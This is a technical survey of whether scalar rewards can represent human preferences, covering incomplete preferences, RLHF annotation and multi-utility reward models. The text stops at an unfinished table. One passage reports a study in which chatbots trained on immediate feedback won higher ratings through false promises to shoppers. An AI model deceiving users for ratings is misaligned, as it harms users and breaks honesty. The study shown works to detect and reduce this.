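*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the role of each assumption. It considers preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and starts with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Under continuity, if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as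 good as $B$.

These four axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$ whose average ranks all the distributions. The reward for an event $e$ after history $h$ can then be the change in utility that it brings,

$$r(e; h) = u(h \cdot e) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot e$ is the history with $e$ added at the end. The rewards along a trace add up to its utility, apart from the constant utility of the empty history. But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far.

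To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put the same event $e$ in front of two possible futures $A$ and $B$. The axiom requires the strength of preference between them to change by a factor $\gamma(e)$ that depends only on $e$. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

$$u(e \cdot h) = r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u(h)$$

for some reward $r$ and some discount $\gamma(e)$ between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues connect this with two axioms that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022. One, called Memoryless, says that putting the same event in front of two futures never changes which is preferred, and it corresponds to allowing any non-negative discount. The other, Additivity, corresponds to having no discount at all.

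Someone who wants variety violates the fifth axiom. After visiting tulips, they prefer to see daisies next, and after visiting daisies, they prefer tulips. Their preference between the same two continuations reverses depending on what came before, and no non-negative factor $\gamma(e)$ can produce that reversal. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state example of Abel and colleagues fails for the same reason.

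If a person's preferences violate only the fifth axiom, a reward can still represent them, but it has to depend on history. If the preferences violate completeness, no single reward can represent them, even one that depends on history.

### Giving the reward a memory

A reward can depend on history without requiring the whole history to be stored. With the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, the formula for the change in utility gives Bob's robot the following rewards.

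| Types visited so far | Reward for tulips | Reward for daisies or orchids |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| tulips only | – | 2 |
| daisies only or orchids only | 2 | 2 |
| two or more | 0 | 0 |

The trace $td$ earns $1 + 2 = 3$, and $dt$ earns $0 + 2 = 2$. These rewards, summed without discounting, reproduce Bob's completed ranking exactly, including the ties that no Markov reward on location could represent. The robot needs to remember only which of the four rows it is in.

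This table is a small *reward machine*. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them as events occur, and a rule for choosing which reward function applies at each move. If the learner treats the pair (location, memory state) as its state, the reward becomes Markov again and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Rahmani and Fu's preference automaton uses the same kind of memory, but its states carry ranks instead of rewards.

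Finite memory is not always enough. Pitis treats histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the same preferences over what to do next, but warns that this may require infinitely many states even if the original environment is finite. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with their length, which Abel and colleagues give as a practical reason for sticking to Markov rewards.

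Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines, by which rankings of policies each can produce. They assume finite sets of states and actions, infinite trajectories, and policies whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state. Reward machines can produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, since a machine may always use the same reward function. But they cannot produce some rankings that linear temporal logic can. A small change in a policy changes its value under a reward machine only a little, but can sharply change the probability that it satisfies a logical condition. For example, suppose an agent leaves a room with probability 0.001 at each step. As that probability falls to 0, the expected discounted reward for leaving shrinks smoothly to 0. The probability that the agent eventually leaves stays at 1 until the per-step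 probability reaches 0, and then drops to 0.

Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies. Arbitrary functions from trajectories to real numbers cover all three approaches, but Subramani and colleagues describe them as generally intractable to optimise. They also argue that all 17 ways of specifying an objective rank policies by a total preorder. Some use several rewards internally, but all of them still compare every pair of policies. Memory, logic and scores for whole trajectories can therefore each help with order, but none of them, as defined in that paper, leaves two policies incomparable.

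When memory is impractical, a designer can approximate a trajectory score with Markov rewards. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, give a method that chooses the trajectory scores and the step rewards together. It minimizes the total squared difference between the scores and the summed rewards, while preserving the person's ranking and fixing the best trajectory's score at 1 and the worst's at 0. The rewards can vary by step, which makes them more flexible than a fixed reward. If $\delta$ is the square root of the minimized total, a policy that is optimal for the approximation falls short of the best by at most $2\delta$.

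The guarantee can be uninformative for a person who wants variety. Over two visits, such a person might have the ranking $td \succ dt \succ tt \succ dd$. Under any step rewards, the scores of $td$ and $dt$ have the same sum as those of $tt$ and $dd$. In the person's own scores, $td$ has 1, $dd$ has 0, and $dt$ is slightly above $tt$, so the first sum is larger by slightly more than 1. The best fit spreads this error evenly, so each of the four traces is off by slightly more than 0.25 and $\delta$ is slightly more than 0.5. The bound on the loss is then slightly more than 1, the length of the whole scale.

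The actual loss is smaller but hard to predict. The fit lowers $td$ to about 0.75 and raises $tt$ by about 0.25. Original scores of 0.3 and 0.7 for $tt$ fit equally well, but $td$ stays on top only if the method chooses 0.3. If it chooses 0.7, $tt$ ends up on top, even though the person ranks it third.

### Optimal policies without a reward

Scores for whole sequences are enough to compare sequences, but a robot in an uncertain world compares probability distributions over sequences. Even when preferences over distributions are complete and memory is unlimited, there may be no reward that represents them.

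Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study this case with a model they call the *Direct Preference Process*. It consists of an environment, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history, and, instead of a reward, a preference relation on probability distributions over complete trajectories. The sets of observations and actions are finite, and every trajectory has the same finite length.

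In one of their examples, a gardener cares first about the chance that the robot pollinates the tulips, and uses the expected number of other flowers only to break ties. Let $C$ be tulips and daisies for certain, $B$ tulips alone for certain, and $A$ no flowers. The gardener prefers $C$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A$. If the average of a reward ranked these outcomes, some gamble between $C$ and $A$ would have to be as good as $B$. But any gamble with a positive chance of $A$ lowers the chance of tulips, so it is worse than $B$, and a gamble with no chance of $A$ is just $C$, which is better than $B$. So no reward can represent this preference, however much history it depends on.

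The gardener's problem still has an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the preference over distributions is a total preorder and is *consistent*. A preference is consistent if, whenever distribution $B$ is at least as good as $A$, mixing each with the same distribution $C$ in the same proportions leaves the mixture with $B$ at least as good as the mixture with $A$. A policy is optimal if at every point in every possible history no single action would improve on it, so a planner can work backwards from the end, as it would with a reward. Totality isn't enough without consistency, because Colaço Carr and colleagues also construct a total preorder for which the best plan from the start requires an action that is no longer best when the agent has to take it.

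This result weakens the assumption that learning from preferences requires a reward. It doesn't extend to Bob's original preference, because Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that every pair of distributions is comparable. With $p_2 \parallel p_3$, there may be no available policy that is at least as good as every alternative.

### What people judge in a short clip

All these results take the preferences as given, but RLHF has to infer them from people's answers. Time can cause another error if people compare short clips by something other than the rewards inside them. Pitis had already pointed out that it is unclear whether people compare trajectories by what did happen or by what could have happened.

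Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, contrast the usual assumption, that people compare the summed rewards of two clips, with the assumption that they compare *regret*. Regret measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. With deterministic moves and no discounting, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

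where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can still collect from state $s$.

Suppose each step costs 1 point until a robot reaches its goal, and two clips both start six steps away. In the first clip the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends four steps from the goal, so its regret is $-6 - (-2 - 4) = 0$. The second ends eight steps away, so its regret is $-6 - (-2 - 8) = 4$. Most people would surely prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues report that regret fitted a set of human comparisons from their earlier work better than summed reward did, although this evidence comes from one data set.

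If people judge by regret but training assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function approximates the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. With a perfect fit, using this function as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the best available total from every state is 0 and an agent gets it only by taking a best action each time.

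An imperfect fit can mislead the agent. If the estimate for the best action is slightly above 0 in some states, the agent may gain by looping instead of finishing. If it is slightly below 0, the agent may gain by ending the task early. Knox and colleagues shifted the estimates so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0. In 90 small grid worlds, an agent trained on the shifted estimates then did as well as one that picked the highest-scoring action. A simulated rater who judged regret made the comparisons, so these experiments show how the error affects learning but don't test how people judge.

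The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, the moves are deterministic and both segments run to the end of the task. $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is then the same for both, and there is no reward left to collect afterwards. Comparing complete traces in Bob's garden would therefore avoid the error if the robot's moves were deterministic. Comparing complete traces wouldn't help with incomparability, because Knox and colleagues apply the same logistic function to the difference in regret that Bradley–Terry applies to the difference in rewards.

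## What do people's comparisons say when neither option is better?

Suppose Bob can't choose between $t$ (tulips only) and $dt$ (daisies, then tulips). He may not know whether the tulips will last until the robot gets to them, in which case a weather forecast might settle it. He may be unsure whether "better" means more seed this year or a prettier garden. Or he may know everything relevant and understand the question, but still have no rate at which he would trade early tulips for a wider range of flowers.

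Drago and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from Alexis Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke (1995), who separate missing data, ambiguous requests and irrationality from a real conflict between the options. Drago and colleagues model only the conflict, and they note that practical methods don't distinguish it from the other causes.

Pooling several people's answers can also produce unranked pairs. For example, one parcel customer may care most about condition and another about speed. Both prefer the prompt, intact parcel to the other two, but the first ranks the late parcel above the dented one and the second does the reverse. The comparisons they agree on form an incomplete preorder, even though each customer can rank all three parcels. A developer who sees only their combined votes gets an even split between the late and dented parcels, which could also come from one undecided person choosing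 at random.

The result also depends on the rule for combining votes. Three people with the rankings $x \succ y \succ z$, $y \succ z \succ x$ and $z \succ x \succ y$ don't all agree on any pair, so a rule that requires unanimity leaves every pair unranked. Majority voting produces a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives such cycles as the reason no scalar reward can fit every pooled comparison.

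### When people may decline to choose

If hesitation were only noise, people allowed to decline a choice would do so haphazardly. In one of several economic experiments on this, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone choices between a gamble and a sure amount to a later session, and subjects did so even when it cost them a little. Someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay. But Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that treating postponement as evidence of incomplete preferences assumes a link between such preferences and a taste for keeping one's options open.

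Their own experiment uses two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Urn A has a stated mix, which changes by five balls from one question to the next over 21 questions. Urn B has an unknown mix that stays the same. For each question, subjects can pick an urn or choose "I am indifferent", which leaves the choice to a fair chance device. They win €15 if a ball of their colour is drawn. A subject who puts the chance of winning with urn B at a single number, such as 40 percent, should be indifferent at most once. A subject who thinks the chance is between 33 and 47 percent can't rank urn B against an urn A with a 35, 40 or 45 percent chance, and may choose "I am indifferent" all three times.

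Cettolin and Riedl analysed the 35 of 55 subjects who made no plainly inferior choice in the first and last questions. Of these, 48 percent left the decision to chance at least twice. Carelessness about near-ties is unlikely to explain this, because in a second experiment, where a sure €7.50 replaced urn B, 90 percent of the subjects analysed left the decision to chance at most once. In a third experiment, the prize for urn B rose to €20, and the choices left to chance shifted towards higher odds for urn A, as the theory of a range of beliefs predicts.

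The samples are small, though, and a liking for hedging could produce some of the same behaviour. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, conclude only that the pattern is inconsistent with complete preferences that also satisfy certainty independence. Under this condition, roughly, mixing two options with the same bet of known odds leaves the preference between them unchanged. They designed a further experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones that violate the condition.

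In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) approach the same problem by identifying the choices that broad classes of complete preferences would allow, and count only choices outside that set as evidence of incompleteness. They find that choices that didn't fit standard expected utility often fell outside the set too, and conclude that people leave decisions to chance for all three reasons: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

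Subjects in the urn experiments lack information about the odds. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tested whether people also hesitate when they have that information. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles that paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti had an algorithm predict a different choice from each subject's answers, ignoring every "don't know", and paid the subject according to the predicted choice.

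Of these subjects, 39 percent used "don't know" at least once, but those who did used it for only 3.3 of 50 questions on average. It made up 2 to 3 percent of all comparisons, and exact ties made up about 4.5 percent. Subjects who were sure of the odds were nearly as likely to use it at least once as those who weren't (36 percent compared with 43 percent). When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the odds, the share who used it stayed the same. They conclude that the hesitation came mainly from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they were willing to take.

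The same subjects also answered the questions without the "same" and "don't know" options. They then violated transitivity far more often, and the pairs they had called tied or unknown accounted for about a third of the violations. Between the two rounds, 95 percent reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as hidden incompleteness, but random slips could produce a similar result. With 50 pairs, a slip rate of 5 percent would produce at least one reversal in 92 percent of people. Better evidence for hidden incompleteness is that the pairs with the most reversals were also the pairs on which other subjects most often answered "don't know". Subjects used that answer mostly for gambles that were relatively far apart, which suggests it didn't just mean "too close to call".

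Other studies support this. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that most subjects who deferred choices departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, not by choosing inconsistently. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these subjects' behaviour better than rational choice did. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews older evidence in which people either chose between two options or adjusted one until it was as good as the other. Both procedures should reveal the same trade-off, but people give more weight to the more prominent criterion when choosing than when adjusting.

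Hesitation has a pattern, and some of it remains even when people have full information. How common this is in RLHF is unclear, because the gambles studied were for a few dollars and are among the easiest things to compare. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choice approximates people's tastes fairly well in such simple cases. But when they made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of subjects who answered "don't know" at least once rose to 76 percent. A preorder may also be too restrictive a model, because it allows failures of completeness but not of transitivity, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both together in its data.

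### How consistent are annotators?

Benavoli and colleagues point out that an annotator who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time. An annotator who isn't paying attention may do the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in two datasets where the same person had rated similar items: PRISM (ratings of AI answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

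In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no opinion to report. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the cases and had selected them for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common each cause is among annotations in general.

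The Kanye West example comes closest to a conflict of values, since balance and directness favour different scores. But it doesn't establish incomparability, because each annotator gave one answer a number, and a rating scale can't leave two answers unranked. The formal framework of Ghafouri and colleagues has a similar gap. For each pair, an annotator either prefers one option, prefers the other, or has no genuine preference. Someone who has thought hard and concluded that neither option is better therefore falls into the same class as someone who hasn't read them. If developers exclude inconsistent annotators, they may exclude both kinds of people.

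Filtering out inconsistent annotators also changes the harm judgements. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm judgement for 18.6 percent of prompts. So averaging over more annotators wouldn't simply cancel out the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

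### Why a tie label doesn't record incomparability

When an annotator hesitates between two options, RLHF researchers usually force a choice, record a tie or discard the pair. Only a tie label leaves any trace of the hesitation. Christiano and colleagues split each tie evenly between the two options, but a statistician can instead treat it as a third outcome.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model of this kind in 1967. A rater names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold $\eta$, so that

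$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \eta), \qquad P(2 \succ 1) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1 - \eta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is a noisy version of the margin rule that failed for the parcels. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead adds a third term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}.$$

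The parameter $\nu$ sets how readily people declare ties. In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal and become less likely as the scores move apart. If the people who name a winner split evenly between two options, an exact fit requires equal scores.

Suppose the parcel raters can now press a tie button, and do so whenever they can't choose. As before, $a$ is the late, intact parcel, $a'$ is the same parcel an hour less late, and $b$ is the prompt, dented one. Raters press the button in 80 percent of comparisons that involve $b$ and otherwise split evenly. They never press it when comparing $a'$ with $a$, and they choose $a'$ 90 percent of the time. In Davidson's model, the even splits would require all three scores to be equal, which would make ties as common between $a'$ and $a$ as in the other comparisons. With equal numbers of each comparison, the model's best fit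 is a compromise, with scores of about 1.6, 0 and −1.6 for $a'$, $b$ and $a$ and $\nu \approx 3.8$.

| Comparison | Recorded: first / tie / second | Predicted: first / tie / second |
|---|---|---|
| $a'$ and $a$ | 90% / 0% / 10% | 55% / 43% / 2% |
| $a'$ and $b$ | 10% / 80% / 10% | 34% / 59% / 7% |
| $b$ and $a$ | 10% / 80% / 10% | 34% / 59% / 7% |

The model predicts that people will often report a tie between $a'$ and $a$, but nobody did. It also predicts that raters who choose between $a'$ and $b$ will pick $a'$ about five times as often as $b$, but they picked each equally often. The model treats every tie as evidence that two scores are close, whereas these raters pressed the tie button because they found the options incomparable. A separate "incomparable" button would record this difference, but a model that gives each outcome a single score still couldn't represent it.

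### Judging before the consequences arrive

People sometimes hesitate or choose wrongly because they have to guess what will happen next, as when a rater sees only half of a robot's run. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes that people's comparisons depend partly on what they believe the agent can do. Two raters with the same preferences could then disagree about a clip if only one of them expects the robot to recover from a mistake.

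A chatbot's answer can distort the rater's guess about the outcome. A shopper may rate a conversation highly because the chatbot falsely promised that a television had the right resolution. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such feedback *foresight*, since it depends on the person's prediction of the outcome. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what results, then collects the feedback. The simulation of outcomes doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so a false promise no longer earns a better rating.

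Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A large language model supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task in place of human evaluators. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction ratings while the actual value of the purchases fell. The researchers then tested two versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

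| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the chatbots apart before they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that early feedback can mislead training, at least when the later facts are as clear as whether a television meets a stated requirement. It is weak evidence about conflicts of value, because each shopper had a definite requirement and a single number measured the result. Hindsight could help Bob if he hesitates because he doesn't know how long the tulips will last, but more of it won't help if he has seen both gardens at the end of the season and still can't rank them.

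### Telling the sources apart

An elicitation can separate these cases by changing one thing at a time and asking again.

| Reason for hesitating | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | Slightly improve one option | The person picks the improved one |
| Information is missing | Supply the facts or show the outcomes | The choice settles |
| The question is ambiguous | State what "better" means | The choice settles, perhaps differently for different meanings |
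| The data pool different rankings | Look at each person's answers separately | Each person answers consistently |
| The person isn't paying attention | Include a pair with an obvious winner | The person makes mistakes there too |
| The person's values conflict | Make each of these changes | The pair stays unranked, at least until one option improves a lot |

The small-improvement test works even if raters have to pick one option. Under Bradley–Terry, if raters choose $a'$ over $a$ 90 percent of the time and split evenly between $a$ and $b$, they should also choose $a'$ over $b$ 90 percent of the time. If they still split evenly, $a$ and $b$ were not simply tied. Twenty independent answers are usually enough to distinguish these cases. A rater who chooses $a'$ with 90 percent probability has about a 96 percent chance of choosing it at least 16 times, compared with about 0.6 percent for a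 rater who is guessing.

Comparing $a'$ with $a$ is an essential control, because an improvement that nobody notices can't break even a true tie. Suppose a rater can't rank a cautious chatbot answer against a blunt one, and a developer removes a clumsy repetition from the cautious answer. The test is informative only if the rater reliably prefers the edited answer to the original.

The developer also has to run the test on one person at a time. If half the raters put condition first and the other half speed, their votes split evenly both between $a$ and $b$ and between $a'$ and $b$, although every rater has a complete ranking. Missing information can have the same effect, since an hour's improvement doesn't tell anyone how badly the other parcel is damaged. So the test can rule out a tie, but the developer needs the other changes in the table to find out why the pair is unranked. Stating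 the criterion may also change raters' answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether researchers can lead people to express preferences that fit the model used in training. A rater who has learned to apply one criterion may stop reporting a conflict that still matters to them.

As a related check, Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects to compare a gamble with itself, and almost everyone answered "exactly the same" rather than "don't know". They also included gambles that paid more than others whatever happened. If someone can't rank $p$ against $r$, they shouldn't strictly prefer $r$ to a gamble that is better than $p$. Nielsen and Rigotti report that the "don't know" answers largely conform to such predictions.

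People also need a reason to use the labels honestly, since "can't compare" is an easy way to skip a hard question. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addresses the same problem for ties by letting subjects pick several items from a menu. If that menu later determines their reward, subjects who left something out choose again, and they lose money if they take an item they had left out. Subjects who picked everything get an item at random, so anyone who has a favourite risks not getting it by claiming to be indifferent.

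Existing RLHF data rarely allow even the simplest of these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person seldom judges the same output twice in the more widely used datasets.

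## How can several rewards represent what one cannot?

A developer can use an "incomparable" label only if the reward model can leave two outcomes unranked. The smallest change that allows this is to keep one score per outcome but change how scores determine the ranking.

### Thresholds and intervals

Under the margin rule that failed for the parcels, $x$ is better than $y$ only when $u(x) > u(y) + \sigma$ for some fixed threshold $\sigma$. This kind of strict preference is called a *semiorder*. We can keep this rule, count two outcomes as equally good only when their scores are identical, and treat all other pairs as incomparable.

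Bob's original preference fits this rule. With a threshold of 1, the rule compares all 120 pairs of traces correctly if the traces in $p_1$ score 4, those in $p_2$ score 2.2, the trace in $p_3$ scores 2, and those in $p_4$ score 0. So one number per outcome can sometimes represent an incomplete preorder, provided that a difference of 0.2 means "incomparable". Ordinary reinforcement learning treats any higher score as better, so it would favour $p_2$ over $p_3$.

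The preferences over the parcels still don't form a semiorder, because no semiorder can contain three outcomes in a strict order, $a'' \succ a' \succ a$, and a fourth that is incomparable with all three.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that a threshold models the hesitation of a person who can't discern small differences, and they reserve proper incomparability for a person with several utilities in mind. Choosing the wrong one of two options within a threshold of each other loses at most $\sigma$, but when the person's utilities rank two options in opposite orders, either choice may give up a great deal on one criterion.

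An interval is more flexible than a single score. $x$ counts as better than $y$ only when all of $x$'s interval lies above all of $y$'s, and identical intervals represent ties. The strict preference is then an *interval order*. If $a$, $a'$ and $a''$ sit at the points 0, 1 and 2 and the dented parcel $b$ gets the interval from 0 to 2, then $b$ overlaps all three, which keep their order. Widening $b$'s interval accommodates a longer chain of improvements.

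Intervals fail once the dented parcel can improve too. Bring back $b'$, the less badly dented one, which the customer prefers to $b$ but can't rank against any late parcel. Write $l$ and $r$ for the lower and upper ends of an interval. The two improvements require $l(a') > r(a)$ and $l(b') > r(b)$. Since $b'$ isn't better than $a$, its interval can't lie wholly above $a$'s, so $l(b') \le r(a)$. Putting these together gives

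$$l(a') > r(a) \ge l(b') > r(b),$$

which makes $a'$ better than $b$, although the customer can't rank them. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that for finite sets this pattern of two separate chains is the only obstacle to an interval representation. It is hardly exotic, since it appears whenever each of two incomparable options can get slightly better in its own way.

### A vector of scores

Two scores can describe the parcels, one for speed and one for condition. Let $a$ be $(0, 3)$, $a'$ be $(1, 3)$, $b$ be $(2, 0)$ and $b'$ be $(2, 1)$. One parcel is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores. Then $a'$ is better than $a$, $b'$ is better than $b$, and every other pair is incomparable because one parcel is faster and the other is in better condition.

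This is a *multi-utility representation*. For utility functions $u_1, \dots, u_m$,

$$x \succeq y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_i(x) \ge u_i(y) \text{ for every } i.$$

Equal vectors mean indifference, and disagreement between the scores means incomparability. The vectors $(3,3)$, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,0)$ for $p_1$ to $p_4$ represent Bob's preference. Each score alone is a linear extension of that preference. The first ranks $p_2$ above $p_3$ and the second reverses them, but Bob's preference includes only the rankings on which both scores agree.

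Every preorder has such a representation if the number of scores is unlimited. For each outcome $z$, let $u_z(x)$ be 1 if $x \succeq z$ and 0 otherwise. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x \succeq z$ whenever $y \succeq z$, so $x$ scores at least as high as $y$ on every $u_z$. Conversely, suppose $x$ scores at least as high as $y$ on every $u_z$. Since $u_y(y) = 1$ by reflexivity, $u_y(x) = 1$, which means $x \succeq y$. This argument works for any outcomes, including traces ranked by temporal conditions of any complexity.

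Economists require more, such as a small number of scores or scores that vary continuously. In their 2025 paper on preference feedback, Drago and colleagues trace this work back to Gerard Debreu, who showed in 1954 the conditions under which one utility represents a total order. They credit Efe Ok (2002) and Özgür Evren and Ok (2011) with extending the result to incomplete preferences and several utilities.

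A further version covers lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from expected utility theory and obtained a single utility whose average respects every strict preference, but from which the gaps can't be recovered. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok closed that hole in 2004. If a preference over lotteries is reflexive and transitive and satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity, then there is a set $U$ of utilities such that

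$$p \succeq q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The set of rewards may be infinite. The theorem doesn't cover the gardener who puts the chance of pollinating the tulips before everything else, because that preference violates continuity.

Lotteries also make the sizes of the numbers matter. With the vectors above, a coin flip between $p_1$ and $p_4$ averages $(1.5, 1.5)$, which is incomparable with $p_2$ at $(2, 1)$. Raising $p_1$ to $(10, 10)$ leaves Bob's preferences over guaranteed outcomes unchanged, but the coin flip now averages $(5, 5)$ and beats $p_2$. We therefore can't learn which set of numbers describes Bob's attitude to risk by asking him only about guaranteed outcomes.

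### How many scores are needed?

Suppose a gardener values each type of flower the robot visits but has no way to weigh one type against another. The gardener prefers one outcome to another if it includes all the same types and at least one more. If each outcome includes a type the other lacks, the two are incomparable. With three types, such as tulips, daisies and orchids, two scores cannot represent this preference.

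To see why, consider tulips alone against daisies and orchids together. They are incomparable, so some score must put tulips alone strictly higher. In the same way, some score must put daisies alone above tulips and orchids together. Suppose one score did both. Writing $T$, $D$ and $O$ for the types visited, it would satisfy

$$u(T) > u(DO) \ge u(D) > u(TO) \ge u(T),$$

which is impossible. The same goes for orchids, so the gardener needs three different scores. Three are also enough, one per type, each recording whether the robot visited it.

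The smallest number of scores that can represent a preorder is its *order dimension*, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. They defined it with rankings instead of scores, as the smallest number of linear extensions that jointly reproduce the order, meaning that $x$ is above $y$ in all of them exactly when $x$ is above $y$ in the original. (For a preorder with ties, we first merge the tied outcomes.) Drago and colleagues prove that this number is also the minimum length of a utility vector for trajectories. Bob's preference and the parcel customer's both have dimension 2.

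They also show that constructing a vector of minimum length is NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even deciding whether three scores are enough is NP-complete. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a vector whose length is within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the minimum for $n$ outcomes, for any $\epsilon > 0$.

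A longer vector of rewards is easier to find. Drago and colleagues split the trajectories into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which any two trajectories are comparable. They then build one full ranking per chain, which can place each member of the chain above every trajectory it is incomparable with. Two incomparable trajectories always lie in different chains, so the rankings for those chains order them in opposite ways, and this disagreement represents their incomparability.

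The number of chains equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable outcomes, which can be far more than necessary. With ten types of flower, the gardener needs ten scores, but the 252 ways of visiting exactly five types are all incomparable, so the method produces 252 scores. The method is fast relative to the number of trajectories, but that number can grow exponentially with their length.

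These results concern someone who already has the whole preorder and wants the shortest exact description of it. A developer who learns from comparisons usually begins instead by naming a few criteria and fixing the number of scores.

### Learning a vector from choices

Benavoli and colleagues show in a small simulation that a learner can recover two utilities from choices alone. The simulated person sees a set of options and keeps every option that no other option beats on both utilities. For example, an option with utilities 9.47 and 3.05 eliminates one with 7.25 and 1.79, but the person keeps both it and an option with 9.1 and 8.88, because each is better on one utility. From 100 choices among 60 options, a statistical model called a Gaussian process recovered both utility curves up to a rescaling that preserves their order. The simulated person made no mistakes, and the set-up assumed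 no two options had equal utilities, so the model didn't have to distinguish ties from incomparable pairs.

Comparison-based reinforcement learning, which Drago and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, makes that separation explicit. A rater sees two trajectories and gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The rater doesn't have to say which criteria conflict. Other methods that learn several rewards require more from the rater, such as a separate comparison for each criterion or a preference under stated weights. Rahmani and Fu's remark that RLHF methods don't extend to preorders is therefore out of date as a description of the literature, at least on the theoretical side.

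The method assumes that each trajectory $\tau$ has a utility vector $u(\tau)$ with $d$ entries, one per objective. The probability of each label depends only on the difference $\delta = u(\tau) - u(\tau')$. Drago and colleagues require any sensible model of the labels to behave as follows in extreme cases.

| Difference in utility | Most likely label |
|---|---|
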